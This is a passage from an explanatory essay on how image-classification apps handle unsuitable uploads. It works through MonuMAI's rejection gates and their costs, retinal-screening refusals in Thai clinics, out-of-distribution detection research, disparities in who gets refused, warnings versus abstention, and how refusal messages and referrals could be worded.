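| Unsuitable pictures accepted, out of 50 | 12 | 1 |
| Suitable pictures refused, out of 950 | 96 | 226 |

The gates stop about 11 more unsuitable pictures and refuse about 130 more good ones. They are worth having only if accepting an unsuitable picture costs more than about 11 times as much as refusing a good one. That is hard to believe of an app for sightseers. The required ratio falls quickly as unsuitable pictures become more common:

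| Unsuitable pictures per 1,000 uploads | Additional unsuitable pictures stopped | Additional suitable pictures refused | Cost ratio (W/R) at which the gates break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 134 | 29 |
| 50 | 11 | 130 | 11 |
| 100 | 23 | 123 | 5 |
| 200 | 46 | 109 | 2.4 |
| 370 | 85 | 86 | 1 |

The style gate, which refuses monuments in unlisted styles, accounts for a large part of the suitable pictures refused. Judging by their separate results, the other three gates together would refuse at most about 10% of suitable pictures, or 95 of the 950, which is about as many as the original app refuses. They would let through perhaps 7 to 10 of the 50 unsuitable pictures, mostly monuments in other styles, compared with 12 for the original app. Adding the style gate stops most of these but refuses at least another 130 suitable pictures. On this estimate, MonuMAI could refuse unrelated pictures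 and ordinary buildings while refusing few additional suitable pictures. The estimate is rough, because the published rates for the photograph and building gates are for photographs and buildings in general, not for monuments.

Both tables assume the same mix of unsuitable pictures as in the test set, where 29% were not ordinary photographs of the real world, 29% were ordinary photographs without a building, 28% showed ordinary buildings, and 15% showed monuments in unlisted styles. Sightseers probably send fewer handwritten digits and more churches, which are harder to detect, so the gates might well accept more than 2%.

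Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, raise this problem for image test sets in general. Researchers typically choose a set of categories and then fill each one with pictures they did not select at random, which statisticians call quota sampling. They argue that error rates measured this way don't reliably predict performance in use. They accept that a random sample is possible where some process produces all the pictures, such as a hospital's X-ray department over a year. An app's upload server is another such process, so MonuMAI's developers could replace the assumed figures with measured ones.

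### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

One of the first published studies of a deep-learning system in everyday patient care shows the problems that refusing suitable pictures can cause. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand who used a Google tool that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

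*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a tool that could in principle give a result from a patient's photograph in ten minutes. Nurses had previously sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. But the tool refused images below a certain quality, and the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. It rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for rejections in Thailand.

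Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected image and thought the trip unnecessary. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted.

These were degraded images of the right subject, so the study shows nothing about wrong uploads. It does show that how much a refusal burdens patients depends heavily on what happens next. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed its procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image with the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient. The tool could still refuse the same images, but fewer patients had to travel or miss work unnecessarily.

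Later eye-screening tools have also refused many images. The review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that tools in use found between 3% and 24% of images ungradable. In another study it covers, the software refused 36% of images and an ophthalmologist only 16%, so the ophthalmologist must have been able to grade more than half of the images that the software refused.

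Published accuracy figures can leave out these refusals. *From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94%, but that figure covers only gradable images. If a tool with that sensitivity refuses 20% of images, and does so equally often for people with and without the disease, it will find about 75% of the people with the disease (0.80 × 0.94). Most of the others will be people whose images it refused, and whether they are diagnosed depends on what the clinic does after a refusal.

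Some people whose retinal images cannot be graded have retinopathy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. At their next screening, 10.0% had retinopathy and 28.4% had ungradable images again. When the Scottish programme cannot obtain satisfactory photographs, people can still get a result because it offers them an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye.

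### Unusual pictures and wrong answers

Some researchers argue that a system should refuse when its answer would be wrong, not whenever a picture is unusual. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images. Doubling the brightness reduced the classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, and quadrupling it reduced accuracy to 37.9%. A detector that refused every picture with doubled brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

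The objection has little force for accidental inputs. Guérin and colleagues themselves note that a classifier cannot be correct about a class that is not on its list, so refusing such a picture never discards a correct answer. This holds for both the keyboard and the Romanesque church. The objection does apply when a detector refuses other uploads that the classifier might have classified correctly, such as an unusually bright photograph of a leaf.

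Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss the classifier's errors on in-scope images. Guérin and colleagues simulated one by flagging exactly the test images that were out of distribution. On test sets with new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. The share could be much larger in an app where few uploads are out of scope. If 50 of 1,000 uploads are out of scope and the classifier mislabels 6% of the other 950, a perfect detector prevents 50 wrong answers and lets 57 through.

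Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, likewise want detectors to keep unusual pictures that the classifier gets right and reject ordinary ones that it gets wrong. They compared methods by this standard, using 45 classifiers and 8 test sets, and found that the classifier's plain confidence often worked as well as newer methods or better. This agrees with the later results from *ImageNet-OOD*.

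Predicting errors is a good basis for deciding whether to answer, but the reason for the likely error affects what the user should do next. An app may be right to refuse both a photo of a keyboard and a photo of a leaf with symptoms of two diseases, but only the person who sent the keyboard should look for another picture. An app that explains its refusals therefore needs to recognise unsuitable content as well as predict errors.

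### Systems that cannot wait

When a system has to act whether or not it can classify an image, withholding a label helps only if the engineers have provided a safe alternative. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in a second, and its software cannot request a better picture, so it needs a fallback such as slowing down. Guérin and colleagues describe the loss from unnecessary refusals as lower availability, meaning the system is less often ready to deliver a correct service.

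A delay is acceptable for most accidental inputs, because the person or routing program that chose the picture can choose another. A gardener can photograph the leaf again, and a hospital can send a misrouted knee X-ray to the right model. Emergency scans allow less delay, so if a model refuses one, the scan should still go to a radiologist at once, as it would have without the model.

### Whose pictures the system refuses

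Refusals may also fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that letting a model abstain when it is unsure can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups, even while average accuracy rises.

Eye screening provides some direct evidence about who gets refused. *Retinograd-AI* automatically checks whether retinal images from people with inherited eye diseases are good enough to grade. It passed 80.2% of images for White patients and 67.7% for Asian and mixed patients. Age made a larger difference. It passed 39.0% of images for patients up to 15 years old and 82.5% for those between 30 and 50. Real differences in image quality may explain part of this, since children find it hard to keep still and the disease itself can spoil an image. The pass rate ranged from 27.1% to 93.1% depending on the gene responsible.

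*UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, which studied a general population, reports that participants with an ungradable image of at least one eye were older and lived in more deprived areas than those with gradable images. They were also more likely to be male and non-White, and they had more of the medical conditions the study considered, so the people who most needed a result were less likely to get one.

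Requiring a set number of images can also exclude people. According to *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, the eye-screening system IDx-DR requires two images of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye. A competing system, RetCAD, accepts one to eight images per eye and can analyse a single eye. Missing images prevented an analysis for 7.8% of patients with IDx-DR and 5.7% with RetCAD.

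The evidence on skin tone is less direct. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, trained a skin-disease classifier on a collection with few images of dark skin, then tested how well several methods detected out-of-distribution pictures of different skin tones. The methods did better on dark skin in 13 of 18 comparisons.

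This may not be an advantage, because the detectors may simply have treated dark skin as unusual. If so, they would also refuse suitable pictures of dark skin more often, which Kim and colleagues did not measure. The samples were also small, with only 10 and 9 pictures of dark skin in the two sets of unlisted diseases.

None of these studies measured who receives refusals for accidental inputs. A threshold that rejects pictures of keyboards may also reject suitable pictures from an under-represented group. A single false rejection rate for all users would not show this, but developers can check by comparing rates between groups, using suitable test pictures from each.

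### A warning instead of a refusal

An app can also show an uncertain label with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues call this selective friction and compare it with selective abstention, in which the system withholds the prediction. They argue that either could be unlawful discrimination under British law if the model is uncertain more often about some groups. They argue that the warning is legally preferable because the decision-maker still sees the prediction. They are unsure whether warnings improve decisions, since people struggle to interpret uncertainty and tend to rely too much on models.

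In their cases, an uncertain prediction, such as one about a loan, may still be right, whereas "rust" is wrong for a mistakenly uploaded photo of a keyboard however prominent the warning. A warning therefore suits doubtful cases better than clear ones. It would suit MonuMAI's style gate, which refuses many Gothic and Baroque monuments along with those in other styles. The app could display a warning that the style is uncertain and offer the closest of its four labels to users who want it.

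Showing the closest label with a warning would make a false rejection less harmful, but some visitors would accept that label for a church in another style. That risk seems reasonable for a monument app but may not be for a skin app, because a patient could give more weight to a reassuring result than to the warning beside it.

Withholding an uncertain answer also assumes that a person can do better without it. Sargeant and colleagues think this assumption is often unwarranted. A radiologist can usually read an X-ray without the model, but a tourist who cannot tell Romanesque from Gothic has no answer without it, though a guidebook may help.

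### What to tell the sender

Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues say that models should "gracefully reject irrelevant data" but do not define the phrase. A useful definition is that a refusal is graceful if the sender learns why there is no label and what to do next. A message such as "Unable to process image" gives neither piece of information, so someone who photographed an office block may conclude that the light was poor and photograph it again.

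The monument app could give more specific messages because each of its four gates tests for something users can understand. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues give "non-building" and "unknown style" as examples of reasons for a refusal, but they do not report testing any messages on users. The messages in this table are suggestions.

| Gate that stops the picture | Possible message | What the sender can do |
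|---|---|---|
| Photograph | This does not look like a photograph of a real scene. | Choose another file |
| Building | No building found. | Check the selected picture, or retake it from further away |
| Monument | This looks like an ordinary building. The app covers historic monuments. | Photograph a monument instead |
| Style | This monument may be in a style that the app does not cover. | See the list of styles, or ask for the closest one |

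The message "No building found" is helpful even when it is wrong, because a visitor who meant to send a picture of a cathedral can check whether the cathedral is in it. If it is, they know the app made a mistake and can step back or try another angle. If they sent the wrong picture, they can choose the right one.

"Style not supported" is much harder to check. A visitor who receives this message for a Gothic church may well believe it and leave with a false idea about the building. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more willing to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct. Explanations for refusals could have the same effect, although those studies concern predictions.

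Such false messages could be common. In the example with 50 unsuitable pictures among 1,000 uploads, the style gate would refuse at least about 130 monuments in listed styles. Even if all 50 unsuitable pictures showed monuments in other styles, most people who read "Style not supported" would have photographed a supported style. With the test set's mix, only about seven of the 50 would show monuments in other styles, and the message would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The message should therefore use "may be", as in the table, unless the developers can make the gate far more accurate.

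Skin apps could explain their refusals too. *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography* presents ImageQX, a network that checks whether a skin photograph is good enough for a dermatologist and, if not, gives the reasons. At 15 megabytes, it is small enough to run in a phone app before the picture is sent. It would have stopped 1,819 pictures that were of poor quality or showed no skin, had it been available during data collection. The researchers had not yet tested whether the reasons lead patients to take better pictures.

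### Another picture or another person

Asking for another picture helps when the user has, or can take, a suitable one. It works when the user chose the wrong thumbnail or pressed the shutter too early, and for many blurred photographs. It is worse than useless when the app doesn't cover the subject, such as an office block or an unlisted skin condition, or when hair hides a lesion, because a new photograph will show the same thing. The app should ask for a retake only if it has found a fault that a retake can fix, and it should stop asking after one or two failures.

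Asking for another picture too readily also wastes pictures that a person could use. In the melanoma study, only 45 of the 189 initial submissions were in focus, but 79 were good enough for a clinical decision. A filter that demanded sharp focus would have refused at least 34 usable pictures. Requests for further photographs also left many cases open, and in about a third of them the patient only partly complied. A clinic that relies on retakes needs to contact people who do not reply.

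Referring the user to a person is better when the question is serious and the picture, or the patient, is outside what the model can judge. Someone with an unpigmented lesion needs a doctor, and the message "lesion not supported" alone could leave them thinking the lesion is harmless. The app should tell them that it has not assessed the lesion and that the lack of a result does not mean they are healthy. Referral is unnecessary when someone has uploaded a receipt by mistake.

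The Thai clinics tried both remedies, in a sense. Nurses retook pictures that the tool kept refusing, and patients travelled to specialists who might not have needed to see them. Sending the picture to the specialist first avoided some of those journeys but used specialists' time, which was scarce in a country with about 200 retinal specialists and 4.5 million people with diabetes. A clinic could reserve this review for pictures that show an eye and retake the others.

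When software sends the picture, the refusal message has to reach someone who can correct the error. Suppose a chest model refuses the mistagged knee X-ray. An entry in a server log would help nobody that day, but a message could tell the technologist that the image is tagged "CHEST" and does not appear to show one. The technologist could then correct the tag and send the image to the knee-fracture model.

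When a model refuses an image, the patient's record should show "not assessed", because a doctor may read an empty list of findings as a normal result.
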